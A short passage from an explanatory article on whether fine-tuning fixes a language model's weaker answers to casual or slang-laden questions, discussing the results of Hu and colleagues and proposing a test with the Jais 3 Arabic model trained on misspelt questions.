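Stronger training closed the gap, but mostly by making the model worse on clean questions. Lighter training left clean accuracy almost unchanged and did not help with casual speech. If the model had only a shallow habit of answering casual speakers carelessly, examples of good answers should have corrected it fairly easily. That they didn't suggests misreading or lost information, though the evidence comes from one small model and one lightweight method. Hu and colleagues do not report whether the training helped with typos, which would have shown whether its effect carried over to other kinds of input. The Jais 3 developers trained their Arabic model on misspelt questions with good answers. Comparing it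 on both typos and slang with an otherwise identical model trained without those questions would test this.
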